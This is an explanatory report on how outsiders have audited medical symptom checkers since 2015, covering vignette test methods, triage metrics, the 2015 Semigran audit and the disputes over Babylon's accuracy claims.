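# Outside audits of symptom checkers since 2015 and what they suggest about independent evaluation of AI

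## What symptom checkers do and how outsiders test them

A symptom checker is a website, phone app or chatbot that takes a layperson's symptoms and returns possible causes, advice on how urgently to seek care, or both. Companies make most of them, but health services run them too. NHS England launched an online version of its 111 telephone advice line when the telephone service was taking 1.27 million calls a month, according to *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* (Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues, 2019). *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 13% of German adults had used an app for self-diagnosis by 2020. General chatbots reach far more people, with more than 230 million a week bringing health and wellness questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*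 (2026).

Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care. Bad triage can keep someone with a heart attack at home, or fill an emergency department with people who have colds. In 2015 Semigran, Linder and colleagues ran 45 written cases through 23 free symptom checkers for *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, and other researchers have repeated and revised the exercise since. These researchers could use the products but not see inside them, and outsiders testing the most capable AI systems now face the same question of how much they can learn this way.

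### From question trees to chatbots

*Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* describes a session with Ada, a widely used app. The app asks for the user's age, sex and a few existing illnesses, then for the main complaint, and then asks a series of follow-up questions. At the end, it lists one to five possible conditions and recommends how soon to seek care. Most symptom checkers work roughly this way, but their underlying technology has changed twice.

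The oldest design is the fixed question tree, which clinicians write by hand. Middleton, Butt and colleagues (2016), in *Sorting out symptoms*, describe one used by the British company Babylon. The user picked a body part and answered multiple-choice questions, and each answer could lead to a further question. Some answers, alone or in combination, were "red flags" (such as a seizure, or chest pain with shortness of breath) and triggered advice to go to the emergency department. Others raised or lowered a score of clinical concern, which helped choose among the less urgent outcomes. The program then displayed the most urgent outcome that any of the answers had triggered. Any piece of advice can be traced back to a rule and the person who approved it, which Middleton and colleagues treated as a safety requirement. But the trees take a lot of work to write. A single tree with a branch for every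 possible patient history would grow exponentially, so Babylon's team linked many small ones.

Two years later Babylon described a replacement, a probabilistic system that ranks diseases, in *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018). The system starts with figures on how common each disease is and doctors' estimates of how often each disease produces each symptom. It then uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to turn the user's answers into a probability for every disease in the model. Its next question is the one whose answer would do most to confirm or rule out the disease under consideration. Ada also uses this type of model.

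The most recent symptom checkers are chatbots built on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next words. One example is ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI announced in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). The user describes the problem in ordinary prose and gets a prose reply, with any advice on urgency somewhere in the text. In July 2026, OpenAI opened the feature to American users generally (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). The model has since been able to draw on medical records and Apple Health data as well, if the user connects them. No doctor wrote the steps that lead from symptom to advice, and the same words typed twice may produce different answers.

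The older designs are still in use. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for prospective studies of automated triage with real primary care patients and found four. All four tested rule-based tools or decision trees, so this evidence does not cover chatbots.

### Why a good diagnosis can come with bad advice

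A symptom checker can identify the right disease and still give the wrong advice about how urgently to seek care. In 2020, Schmieding and colleagues reused the 2015 cases to test 22 symptom checkers. The tools listed the correct diagnosis first in 234 evaluations, but their triage advice was wrong in 88 of these (37.6%). Among the tools that offered both diagnosis and triage, diagnostic accuracy explained less than 0.1% of the variation in triage accuracy.

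Urgency depends on the worst plausible explanation as well as the most likely one. For example, a patient's chest pain might have a 95% chance of being heartburn and a 5% chance of being a heart attack. If staying at home with a heart attack causes 100 units of harm and a needless hospital visit causes 1, the expected harm is 0.05 × 100 = 5 for staying at home and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for going to hospital. The patient should therefore go to hospital, even though heartburn is more likely. Babylon's 2018 system made this type of calculation separately from its ranking of diseases. It combined each disease's probability with the harm that would follow under each possible piece of advice, added a penalty for excessive caution, and let red-flag rules override the result.

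A tool can also get the diagnosis wrong and the triage right, as when it mistakes a clot in the lung for a heart attack. Some mismatches may arise because a developer in one country assigns a condition an urgency level that would be wrong in another country's health system. Schmieding and colleagues doubt that this explains all the mismatches, because countries differ little over what counts as an emergency.

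*The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies and found that symptom checkers put the right diagnosis first in 19% to 38% of cases and gave the right triage advice in 49% to 90%. This comparison makes triage look somewhat better than it is, because a tool that picks one of three urgency levels at random will be right a third of the time, while one that picks at random among hundreds of diseases will almost never be right. Wallace and colleagues still argue that it is fairer to expect accurate triage than accurate diagnosis, since doctors would also need blood tests or scans to establish many diagnoses.

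### The steps of a vignette test

Most of the large comparisons use vignettes, which are short written descriptions of real or fictitious patients. Later studies followed the method of the 2015 audit and amended it over the next decade. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) turns those amendments into a standard procedure.

Testers begin by choosing cases. Semigran and colleagues drew theirs from textbooks and other medical sources, 15 for each of three levels of urgency: emergencies such as a clot in the lung, problems for an ordinary appointment such as a middle-ear infection, and complaints fit for self-care such as a viral cold. Whether textbook cases are a fair test was later disputed. Kopka and Feufel propose sampling real patients instead, with complaints in the same proportions as symptom checkers receive them, and suggest 45 cases as a practical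 minimum. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (2025) takes the unusual approach of using real incidents of wrong triage from the files of regulatory authorities.

Each case then needs a correct answer, called the gold standard. In 2015 two physicians rated every case separately and discussed their disagreements. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, had three physicians assign each case one of four levels using clinical guidelines. Doctors often disagree about urgency, so Razzaki and colleagues had a judge name the least and most urgent acceptable advice, and counted any answer within that range as appropriate. This rule is more forgiving than requiring a single correct level, so scores under the two rules are not directly comparable.

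Entering a case takes judgement because the tool asks about details that the vignette leaves out. A doctor tends to fill these in from experience, while a layperson may guess or ignore the question. Schmieding and colleagues had physicians add likely details beforehand, such as when the complaint began and how bad the pain was, and then had an assistant with no clinical training enter the cases. Kopka and Feufel recommend having at least two people enter every case, answering "not sure" when the vignette lacks the information, and recording the advice that most of them receive. With a chatbot, the tester must also write the prompt and decide whether the model may answer freely or has to pick from a list, as Ramaswamy and colleagues required.

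Testers then map each tool's advice onto the common urgency levels. Babylon's 2018 system had six outcomes, and "call an ambulance" and "go to A&E" (the British emergency department) both plainly mean emergency. "See a GP within six hours" is harder to place on a three-level scale. Five of the 22 tools in the 2020 test only separated emergencies from everything else. Schmieding and colleagues counted advice as wrong if it was too vague to place, then repeated the main analysis without the tools that gave such advice to see whether this choice mattered.

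The testers then count the results, and must decide which cases to include in the denominator. Testing 22 tools on 45 cases should give 990 evaluations, but Schmieding and colleagues obtained 796 because most tools could not handle every case. Some accepted only adults, for example. They left the missing cases out of each tool's total, which was reasonable but can raise a tool's score if it declines cases it would have got wrong.

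### The measures, on thirty invented cases

Suppose testers run 30 cases, ten at each of three levels, through two symptom checkers, A and B. The table shows how many cases received each kind of advice.

| Gold standard | A: emergency | A: appointment | A: self-care | B: emergency | B: appointment | B: self-care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency (10 cases) | 9 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Appointment (10 cases) | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
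| Self-care (10 cases) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the advice matches the gold standard. A matches it in 9 + 7 + 5 = 21 of 30 cases and B in 5 + 7 + 9 = 21 of 30, so both have an accuracy of 70%.

Under-triage is advice less urgent than the gold standard. A under-triages one of the 30 cases (3.3%) and B under-triages eight (4 + 1 + 3, or 26.7%). Over-triage is advice more urgent than the gold standard. A over-triages eight cases (3 + 1 + 4, or 26.7%) and B over-triages one (3.3%).

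Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that the tool flags as emergencies. A flags 9 of 10 (90%) and B flags 5 of 10 (50%). Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that the tool does not flag. Of the 20 non-emergencies, A wrongly flags 4, so its specificity is 16/20 (80%), and B flags none, so its specificity is 20/20 (100%).

So two tools can be equally accurate even though one is much more dangerous. A's mistakes mostly waste time and money, while B tells half of the people with an emergency to make an appointment or look after themselves. Sensitivity alone is also an inadequate measure, since a program that labels every case an emergency reaches 100%, with a specificity of zero and an accuracy of 33% on these cases. iTriage, a real product, did exactly this in the 2015 data.

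A symptom checker's score depends as much on the mix of cases as on the tool. If the 30 cases were instead 3 emergencies, 9 appointments and 18 self-care complaints, which is probably closer to everyday life, and both tools kept their success rates at each level, A would be expected to get 2.7 + 6.3 + 9 = 18 right, or 60%. B would be expected to get 1.5 + 6.3 + 16.2 = 24 right, or 80%. B, the more dangerous tool, would then score much higher while still missing half the emergencies. A mix heavy in emergencies distorts scores in the other direction. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026), 25 of the 50 cases needed immediate emergency care, so a program that sent everybody to hospital would have scored 50%.

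Published rates also use different denominators. B under-triages 27% of all cases but 50% of emergencies, and either figure could appear in a headline. Ramaswamy and colleagues report errors within each urgency level, which makes missed emergencies easier to see. The term "safe" can be used even more loosely. In a study of the Finnish symptom checker Omaolo, reviewed by Alamoudi and colleagues, 97.6% of 877 assessments were classed as safe, although only 53.7% matched the nurse's triage exactly and 17.2% were under-triage. The study's definition of safe included some advice that was less urgent than the nurse's.

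Whether 70% is good depends on how well people do unaided. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reports triage accuracy of 47% to 62% for laypeople on their own, 58% to 76% for language models, and 11.5% to 90% for symptom checker apps. The studies behind these ranges used different cases, so the comparison is rough.

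### Who does the testing, and what they can reach

An outside audit is a test of a released product by people its developer neither employs nor pays. These testers have the same access to the product as any member of the public. They can run as many cases as they like, compare rival products on the same cases, and publish without the developer's permission.

Outside testers cannot read the code. *Evaluation of Four Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Self-Diagnosis Apps on Three Diagnoses* (2020) had to rely on remarks by the chief executives of Buoy and Your.MD to work out how their apps worked. Two products may also be the same engine under different names, and *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* (2024), an audit on heart attacks, dropped two tools for that reason. Outsiders also lack the logs of what real users typed and any record of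 what happened to those users afterwards. Outcomes are hard to track even in studies with real patients, and none of the four real-world studies in the review by Alamoudi and colleagues assessed adverse events.

Outsiders get no advance notice of updates either. Ramaswamy and colleagues published their test of ChatGPT Health in February 2026 and warned that it described a single point in time. In June, OpenAI announced a new model that it said was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. The February results cannot show whether that is true. Some products also disappear. In 2020, Schmieding and colleagues could find only eight of the 15 triage tools from the 2015 audit.

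In a company-run study, the developer of one of the tested products designs, pays for or carries out the work. Both Babylon papers are company-run studies. The developer's access allows tests that no outsider could run. Razzaki and colleagues tested a model that Babylon had not yet released, and adjusted its internal thresholds to see how the results changed. They also brought in an outside judge who did not know which answers came from the machine. But every test case concerned a condition that the system already covered, and some of the doctors who played the patients were Babylon employees. Because the model was unreleased, nobody outside the company could repeat the test when the results came out.

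A regulator's inspector has the legal power to make a manufacturer hand over technical documents and incident reports, and checks them against the rules for medical devices. This check may or may not include measuring how often the product's advice is right. Some products get little inspection before they reach the public. The manufacturers of five of the seven triage tools in the heart attack audit had registered them with the British regulator as Class I devices, the lowest-risk class, for which a manufacturer generally declares its own compliance. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* (2026) notes that products that conform to the device rules still appear to give different and sometimes conflicting results.

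## The 2015 audit of 23 symptom checkers

Hannah Semigran, a research assistant at Harvard Medical School, published the first large audit of symptom checkers in the *BMJ* on 8 July 2015, with Jeffrey Linder, Courtney Gidengil and the senior author, Ateev Mehrotra. In KFF Health News' *The App Will See You Now*, Mehrotra estimates that patients had used symptom checkers more than 100 million times in the previous year, and says few of his colleagues knew the tools existed. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases funded the work, according to Corewell Health, an American hospital group.

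### How the team ran the test

The team searched places such as Apple's App Store and Google Play for "symptom checker" and "medical diagnosis". They kept tools that were free, open to the public, in English and not limited to one type of condition. Semigran and colleagues list 23 tools, of which 19 were American, two British, one Dutch and one Polish. Eleven offered both diagnosis and triage, eight only diagnosis and four only triage, according to Comstock, in *BMJ: Symptom checkers get diagnosis right 34 percent of the time on average*.

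The 45 vignettes came from material that medical schools use to teach and test students, according to a Harvard press release carried by Medical Xpress, *How accurate are symptom checkers?* (2015). They ranged from heart attacks and liver failure to a bee sting. Newsday reports that 26 described common conditions and 19 uncommon ones. Two physicians decided how urgent each case was, and the researchers reduced each case to a standard list of symptoms, which they typed into the tools during 2014. Every product started from the same information, which makes the comparison fairer, but no patients described symptoms in their own words.

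For diagnosis, the researchers noted whether the right disease came first, in the top three or in the top 20. For triage, they sorted the advice into emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. When a tool suggested several places to go at once, they counted only the most urgent one (I.M. Matters, *Online symptom checkers lacked diagnostic and triage accuracy in simulated cases*, 2015). Under this rule, a tool that suggested "emergency department or family doctor" got full credit in an emergency and none in any other case. The rule makes tools look more cautious than they may have seemed to a user, though it is unclear by how much.

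Not every tool was tested on all 45 cases. The 19 that gave diagnoses could have produced 855 evaluations, but the researchers obtained 770. The 15 that gave triage advice could have produced 675, but the researchers obtained 532, or 79%. Some tools, such as the American Academy of Pediatrics' Healthy Children, covered only certain patients. The missing evaluations may have raised some scores.

### What the tools got right and wrong

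These are the main results, as Semigran and colleagues report them:

| Measure | Share of evaluations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 34% | 31% to 37% |
| Correct diagnosis in the top 20 | 58% | 55% to 62% |
| Correct triage, all cases | 57% | 52% to 61% |
| Correct triage, emergencies | 80% | 75% to 86% |
| Correct triage, non-emergencies | 55% | 47% to 63% |
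| Correct triage, self-care cases | 33% | 26% to 40% |

The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. They are about as wide as they would be if all 770 diagnoses, or all 532 pieces of triage advice, were independent. But these came from the same 45 cases, and a confusing case may cause errors in many tools. A different set of 45 cases could easily have shifted the averages by more than the table suggests.

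The tools gave the right triage advice far more often in emergencies than in non-urgent cases, but they were worse at diagnosing emergencies. They put the right disease first in 24% of emergencies and 40% of non-urgent cases, according to Rapaport in *Online symptom-checkers are often wrong*. A tool can produce this pattern by reacting to alarming symptoms or by being cautious about everything.

The results suggest that general caution played a large part. The tools advised self-care in only a third of the cases that called for it, and Schmieding and colleagues calculate that over-triage outnumbered under-triage in the 2015 data by 2.82 to 1. Even so, the tools failed to recommend emergency care for one in five emergencies.

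Some groups of tools did better than others, but the groups were small. Tools that used the Schmitt or Thompson protocols, which nurses follow when giving advice by telephone, were right about urgency in 72% of cases, against 55% for the rest. The researchers' descriptions of the 23 products mention these protocols for only two, Healthy Children and Steps2Care. Comstock reports triage accuracy of 68% for tools from healthcare providers, 59% for those from private companies and 43% for those from insurers and governments. Among the triage tools, the descriptions name an insurer or government body as the owner only for iTriage, which belonged to the insurer Aetna, and the NHS symptom checkers. If those two made up the whole group, its average mostly reflects how badly iTriage did.

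### iTriage and the trouble with rankings

Individual tools scored from 33% to 78% on triage. I.M. Matters attributes the top score to the Harvard Medical School Family Health Guide, a set of questions also available as a printed book. Semigran and Mehrotra worked at the same school, so one of the 23 tools came from their own institution. Harvard's press release lists three other tools as the best at triage and omits the guide.

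I.M. Matters attributes the lowest score to the Mayo Clinic, but this must be a mistake, because the Mayo tool gave no triage advice. The score of 33% belongs to iTriage. According to the audit data, it recommended emergency care every time, so it was right only in the 15 emergencies among the 45 cases. A program that always recommended self-care would also score 33%, but it would miss all 15 emergencies. Neither program would help users decide what to do, because the advice would be the same whatever they typed.

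iTriage's advice may have been less crude than its score suggests. Its options ranged from the emergency department through urgent care and family practice to over-the-counter medication. If it listed several of these together, the researchers' rule would have had them record only the emergency department. Newsday makes the weaker claim that iTriage, Symcat, Symptomate and Isabel always suggested that users seek care.

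Those last three tools had no self-care option, according to the researchers' table, so they could not have scored above 30 out of 45, or 67%. They also pulled down the average for self-care cases. If four of the 15 triage tools got none of these cases right, and all 15 handled similar numbers of them, the other eleven must have averaged about 45% for the overall figure to be 33%. So part of the excess caution that the audit measured came from a few developers' decision never to tell anyone to stay at home. That decision may be defensible for a company worried about being sued, but it makes the tool much less useful to people with colds.

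Rankings by diagnosis have similar problems. The table below combines the researchers' descriptions of six tools with scores from Comstock and KFF Health News.

| Tool | Most diagnoses it could list | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in top 20 | Triage advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabel | 10 | over 40% | 84% | Yes, but never self-care |
| iTriage | 5 | not reported | 77% | Yes |
| Mayo Clinic | 20 | 17% | 76% | None |
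| AskMD | 15 | not reported | 75% | None |
| DocResponse | 5 | 50% | 72% | None |
| WebMD | 99 | not reported | 62% | None |

DocResponse did far better than the Mayo Clinic at listing the correct diagnosis first and slightly worse at including it in the top 20. But DocResponse never listed more than five diseases, so its 72% is a top-five score, while Mayo's score counts up to 20 diseases. Most users would probably prefer the shorter list, and the researchers thought the very long lists were unlikely to help patients.

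According to Harvard's press release, the symptom checkers that were best at diagnosis (Isabel, iTriage, Mayo Clinic and Symcat) were not among the best at triage (Healthy Children, Steps2Care and Symptify). Much of this difference follows from how the products were built rather than from a trade-off between the two skills. Mayo gave no triage advice, and Healthy Children and Steps2Care gave no diagnoses, so only four of the seven tools could have appeared on both lists. Of those four, Isabel, iTriage and Symcat never recommended self-care.

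Such details were easily lost in press coverage. Pharmacy Times turned the audit into a list of the top ten symptom checkers. Jeremy Wyatt, a professor of ehealth research at Leeds who wrote an editorial on the audit, told Reuters (2015) that people with less urgent problems should look for a reliable tool such as DocResponse. DocResponse had the best score for first diagnoses, but it gave no advice on whether to see a doctor.

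### Compared with phone lines, web searches and doctors

Semigran and colleagues argued that a visit to the doctor might be the wrong standard for symptom checkers, because patients use them for quick guidance and do not expect a definitive diagnosis. The researchers preferred to compare symptom checkers with telephone advice lines and web searches, using figures from earlier studies.

Those studies had found that telephone triage was 61% to 69% accurate, judged against a physician who saw the patient in person. The researchers called the symptom checkers roughly equivalent, which is a little generous because the checkers' 57% is below that whole range. However, the studies used different patients, so the gap may not reflect a real difference in accuracy.

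According to the earlier figure, 64% of web searches on urgent symptoms led to pages recommending emergency treatment. The symptom checkers' 80% in emergencies is higher, but iTriage would score 100% on this measure. A fair test would therefore also need to measure how often web searches send people with minor complaints to hospital, which the 64% figure does not cover.

The 2015 audit could not show how far the software lagged behind doctors because, as the researchers acknowledged, no doctors had worked through the 45 cases. The researchers cited a common belief that doctors diagnose correctly 85% to 90% of the time, but noted that doctors had done worse in some vignette studies. In October 2016, Semigran, Mehrotra and others published a direct comparison in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using 43 vignettes. Chambers and colleagues report that physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 72.1%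 of cases, compared with 34% for the symptom checkers, and in their top three in 84.3%, compared with 51.2%.

The comparison was only partly like for like, because it set the average doctor against the average of a very mixed group of programs, some of them poor. Even so, doctors also did better than the best programs in the 2015 audit. The highest score was 50% for putting the right diagnosis first and 71% for listing it in the top three.

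A more serious difference is that the cases were written to train doctors, so the physicians were reading a familiar kind of text, while the software received symptoms through menus and search boxes designed for patients. Isabel's developer, Isabel Healthcare, also objected to the assumption that every tool ranks its answers, and says its list is deliberately unranked. If so, scoring the first diagnosis or the top three measures something the tool wasn't designed to do.

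Other critics doubted that the contest was worth holding. One commentator told Reuters (*Doctors beat online symptom checkers in diagnosis contest*, 2016) that the realistic comparison would be between a doctor with an algorithm and a doctor without one, since such programs depend on a clinician to enter the findings of a physical examination. VisualDx, which sells diagnostic software to doctors, replied that consumer symptom checkers were never meant to replace physicians. In *We could all do better*, the company argues that the more important finding was the doctors' score of 72% on fairly easy cases. VisualDx had a commercial reason to stress the doctors' mistakes, but it is right about what symptom checkers are for. The 2016 result is good evidence that doctors diagnose written cases better than this software did. The comparison did not test triage, or whether a worried person at home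 is better off with the software than without it.

*Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* later used the 2015 cases to compare the tools with laypeople. In that study, 91 American adults without medical training assessed all 45 vignettes and chose the right level of urgency 60.9% of the time. The 15 triage tools from 2015 averaged 58%, and most participants beat all but five of them. This result is more damaging than the tools performing worse than doctors, because the tools are supposed to help laypeople. However, the tools recognised emergencies more reliably than the participants.

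### Wyatt's editorial and the companies' replies

In *Fifty million people use computerised self triage*, a commentary published in the *BMJ* alongside the audit, Wyatt (2015) describes the average triage accuracy as "only 58%" but still sees several uses for the tools. They could help people who are too shy to phone an advice line, have trouble speaking, or are too frail to reach a walk-in centre. They could also help where no clinician is at hand, such as on a plane or an oil rig. Wyatt cites a 1976 study in which people reported their drinking more honestly to a computer than to a doctor. He expects that few doctors would want politicians to treat the tools as a cheap substitute for out-of-hours care.

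Wyatt's main scientific point was that accuracy on vignettes leaves the most important questions open. Nobody knew how patients responded to the advice, or how their own descriptions of their symptoms compared with the language of a vignette. He wanted randomised trials before health services used symptom checkers for triage. Three doctors in Agra, India, wrote the online response that The BMJ posted under his editorial. They welcomed the technology and proposed that experts randomly test the software for inaccuracies.

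Companies responded through reporters and on their own websites. John Wilkinson, who worked on the Mayo Clinic's tool, told KFF Health News that Mayo was only trying to include the correct diagnosis somewhere in the list. By that standard, 76% is a decent score and 17% is irrelevant. The argument is reasonable, and the researchers had reported both measures, but a patient who reads a list of 20 diseases still has to work out which to worry about.

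Isabel Healthcare gave the most detailed reply, *BMJ Symptom Checkers study* (2015), a week after the audit was published. It welcomes the research and points out that Isabel came first on the top-20 measure, but objects that the cases were "very clinical" because they were meant to teach medical students. Semigran and colleagues had already conceded this in their paper, warning that the tools might perform differently when patients used everyday language.

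Isabel Healthcare's complaint that the researchers entered clinical terms also weakens the company's own explanation for its success. Jason Maude, Isabel's co-founder, suggested to KFF Health News that the tool did well because patients could type "tummy ache" instead of searching a menu for "abdominal pain". That feature could hardly have helped if the researchers did enter clinical terms.

The company's second objection was stronger. It argued that many of the self-care cases included information that only a medical professional would have obtained. In one, a boy's eye had been red and irritated for three days. The correct answer was conjunctivitis and self-care, but a clinician had already examined him and ruled out warning signs such as unequal pupils. A parent at home could not be expected to check all of this, and without the examination "see a doctor" may well be the right advice.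 To the extent that other cases were like this one, the researchers counted sensible caution as error, and the 33% score for self-care is too low.

It does not excuse Isabel's own triage score, though. The self-care cases also included complaints such as a bee sting, which a tool with no self-care option would get wrong.

Isabel Healthcare also listed things the audit had not examined, including how many diseases each tool covered, how long it took to use, and whether it changed what people did next. The researchers had themselves called for further work on whether symptom checkers help people make better decisions. The number of diseases deserved more attention than it got, because a tool that covers only a few hundred common conditions has fewer wrong answers to choose from. It may do better than a broader tool on everyday cases but fail completely on a rare one.

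## How companies answered outside testers: Babylon and others, 2016–2023

The companies in the 2015 audit responded with a few remarks to reporters and, in Isabel's case, a page of objections. Babylon argued with doctors, academics and a regulator for years, so its handling of criticism is much better known. Ali Parsa, a former investment banker, founded the London company in 2013, according to MedCity News. It sold video appointments with GPs (family doctors), ran an NHS practice called GP at Hand, and offered its symptom checker as a chatbot.

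### The 2016 study with actors

Babylon published its first large test in June 2016 and reported that its software had outperformed doctors and nurses. A medical expert who worked for Babylon, but had not helped develop the software, wrote 102 vignettes. Three clinicians rated how urgent each one was, and the majority rating became the gold standard. Professional actors then played the patients in mock consultations with 12 doctors and 17 nurses, and ran the same cases through the app.

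Middleton and colleagues give the results as percentages, which convert to these counts:

| | App | Doctors | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies (17 cases) | 17 right | 14 right | 14 right |
| GP appointments (47 cases) | 39 right | 33 right | 31 right |
| Self-care (38 cases) | 34 right | 32 right | 30 right |
| All 102 cases | 88.2% | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| Average time (minutes:seconds) | 1:07 | 3:12 | 2:27 |

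The paper also gives the doctors' accuracy as 75.5% in one place, but the counts show that 77.5% is the right figure.

Babylon stressed that the app had missed none of the 17 emergencies. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A tool that misses one emergency in 20 would still catch all 17 about 42% of the time. The app also didn't raise an unusual number of false alarms. Seven of its 24 emergency warnings were unnecessary, compared with eight of the doctors' 22.

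The company also described the app's advice as 100% safe, against 98% for doctors and 97% for nurses. Babylon's own reviewers decided what counted as unsafe, and the percentages were based on all 102 cases, most of which were not emergencies, so doctors who missed three of 17 emergencies could still score 98%. Middleton and colleagues were surprised that the doctors missed any, and suggested that the actors might have strayed from their scripts. If so, the acting explains some of the gap between the doctors and the app.

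### The 2018 exam claim

Babylon made its best-known claim, that its AI was as accurate as human doctors, on 27 June 2018 at an event streamed live from the Royal College of Physicians in London. According to its press release, which Scientific Computing World carried as *Babylon AI achieves equivalent accuracy with human doctors*, the system scored 81% on a sample of diagnostic questions. The average pass mark for the MRCGP, the final exam for trainee GPs, had been 72% over the previous five years. Parsa told reporters that the machine had passed "with flying colours", according to Digital Health News' *Babylon Health says AI abilities ‘on par with human doctors’* (2018).

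The 81% score does not appear in the study by Razzaki and colleagues that Babylon released with the announcement. On questions based on the exam's written paper, the system had the right disease among its top three suggestions in 13 of 15 cases (86.7%). On questions from preparation books for the clinical skills test, it did so in 27 of 36 (75.0%). The combined result is 40 of 51, or 78%. The advertised figure is probably the plain average of the two percentages, which is 81%. That average gives each of the 15 written questions more than twice the weight of each of the other 36.

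Both figures are above the 72% pass mark, but 51 questions are too few to show that the true score is. The 95% confidence interval around 40 out of 51 runs from about 65% to 88%, which includes the pass mark.

The comparison with doctors was also weaker than it sounded. As Bloomberg reported, 72% was the score trainees needed to pass. Pulse's *Babylon claims its in-app clinical advice is ‘on par’ with GPs* called it the average mark for real doctors, which is a different and presumably higher number. Nobody gave the 51 questions to doctors. The real exam also tests much more than diagnosis, so Razzaki and colleagues warned that their result did not show an ability to pass the full exam, a warning Parsa ignored in his comment.

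The Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets the exam, called the claim "dubious". It said Babylon had used revision questions, which might not match the range or standard of the real ones. Babylon's medical director, Mobasher Butt, told MobiHealthNews that the college was "completely off the mark" and accused it of defending a "financially self-interested status quo". He also complained that the college had issued its statement hours before the paper came out. That complaint was fair, although Babylon decided when to publish the paper.

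The exam questions were a side test. In the main experiment, outside doctors wrote 100 vignettes and GPs played the patients. The chatbot and seven other GPs, whom Babylon had hired as temporary staff, each questioned these "patients", then listed possible diseases and advised on urgency. Babylon's list included the right disease in 80.0% of cases, compared with an average of 83.9% for the doctors, who ranged from 64.1% to 93.8%. An outside judge considered 97.0% of Babylon's triage advice safe, meaning at least as urgent as the minimum he would accept, compared with 93.1% of the doctors' advice.

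Babylon added in its press release that the system was 98% accurate on the conditions that GPs see most often, while the doctors ranged from 52% to 99%. For these figures, the researchers weighted each vignette by how common its disease was. The doctor at 52% had scored 80.9% before the weighting. Razzaki and colleagues explain, though Babylon did not in its press release, that this doctor had missed a very common disease in one vignette and that the weighted results are highly sensitive to a few cases.

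### The Lancet letter and Babylon's reply

Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics at Macquarie University in Sydney, reviewed the study on Twitter the day after the announcement. He then collected his comments into a longer critique in *Paper Review* (Coiera, 2018). In November, he and two other academics, Hamish Fraser and David Wong, published *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, a letter in *The Lancet* (Fraser, Coiera and Wong, 2018).

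Their first objection was that no patients had taken part. Doctors had entered the data, so the study could not show how well the system worked for ordinary users. Coiera added that some of the GPs who played patients were Babylon employees, who might have known how best to enter information. Saurabh Johri, Babylon's chief scientist, replied that none of these employees had helped to develop or test the system. That answers the worry about bias, but the lack of real patients is still a serious limitation. Babylon had used actors in 2016 and chose GPs this time because they would interpret the vignettes more accurately, which made the test more controlled but less like real use.

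Coiera also objected that the test included only diseases the system already covered, and compared this to testing a program on the data used to build it. That comparison went too far, because Razzaki and colleagues reported that the test vignettes were completely separate from those used in development, and Johri repeated this. But a system tested only on diseases it covers has an easier task than one used on patients who might have any disease. Johri replied that the system covered most conditions seen in British general practice, but it left out skin conditions, pregnancy and children, which make up a good deal of a GP's work.

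The doctors had to choose from the same list, so that the judge could not tell their answers from the machine's. Razzaki and colleagues acknowledged that this may have helped the doctors find the right disease but also kept them from giving fuller answers.

A further problem was that the doctors and the software had not seen the same cases. Babylon's system saw all 100, while each doctor saw between 47 and 78, and the paper does not say how the researchers decided who saw which. Doctor B saw the most and did far worse than the others at diagnosis. Coiera said that without Doctor B, the doctors beat Babylon on every diagnostic measure. This is correct, but the margins vary a lot:

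| Measure | Babylon | Seven doctors | Without Doctor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right disease on the list | 80.0% | 83.9% | 87.3% |
| Share of listed diseases that were right | 44.4% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| Combined score | 57.1% | 57.0% | 58.7% |

Johri replied that Doctor B was a registered doctor who regularly saw real patients, and that Babylon would still perform about as well as Doctors A and D. Both points are true, and there was no good reason to exclude Doctor B after the fact. But if one doctor out of seven can determine whether Babylon or the doctors did better, the study had too few doctors to support a claim about doctors in general.

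Coiera's most damaging point was that the researchers had run no statistical tests. Babylon's clearest lead was on safety. Its advice was unsafe in 3 of 100 cases, while the doctors' individual scores imply 29 unsafe recommendations in 396 consultations. A simple test on these numbers gives a p-value of about 0.12, so a gap this large could quite easily be chance. Johri said that the study was a pilot, meant to make an initial comparison through summary statistics. Summary statistics are reasonable for a pilot, but they are a weak basis for an international press announcement.

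Finally, Coiera criticised the use of a single outside judge, with only Babylon's own GPs to check his ratings. He feared that in-house judges would be biased, but they were harsher than the outsider, rating the system's triage advice as safe in 81% to 90% of cases, compared with his 97%. One of them found only 52% of the system's lists of diseases acceptable, against an average of 84% for the doctors' lists. The disagreement supports Coiera's broader argument that one judge was not enough, since with a different judge Babylon might have had no grounds to say that its diagnoses were as good as a doctor's.

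The letter found no convincing evidence that the system could outperform doctors "in any realistic situation" and concluded that it might do significantly worse. It also praised Babylon for publishing a fairly detailed account of its methods. In a statement to *The Times*, quoted in Postelnicu's *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam*, Babylon emphasized this praise and said it was unrealistic to expect AI to compete with specialist doctors in every area of medicine.

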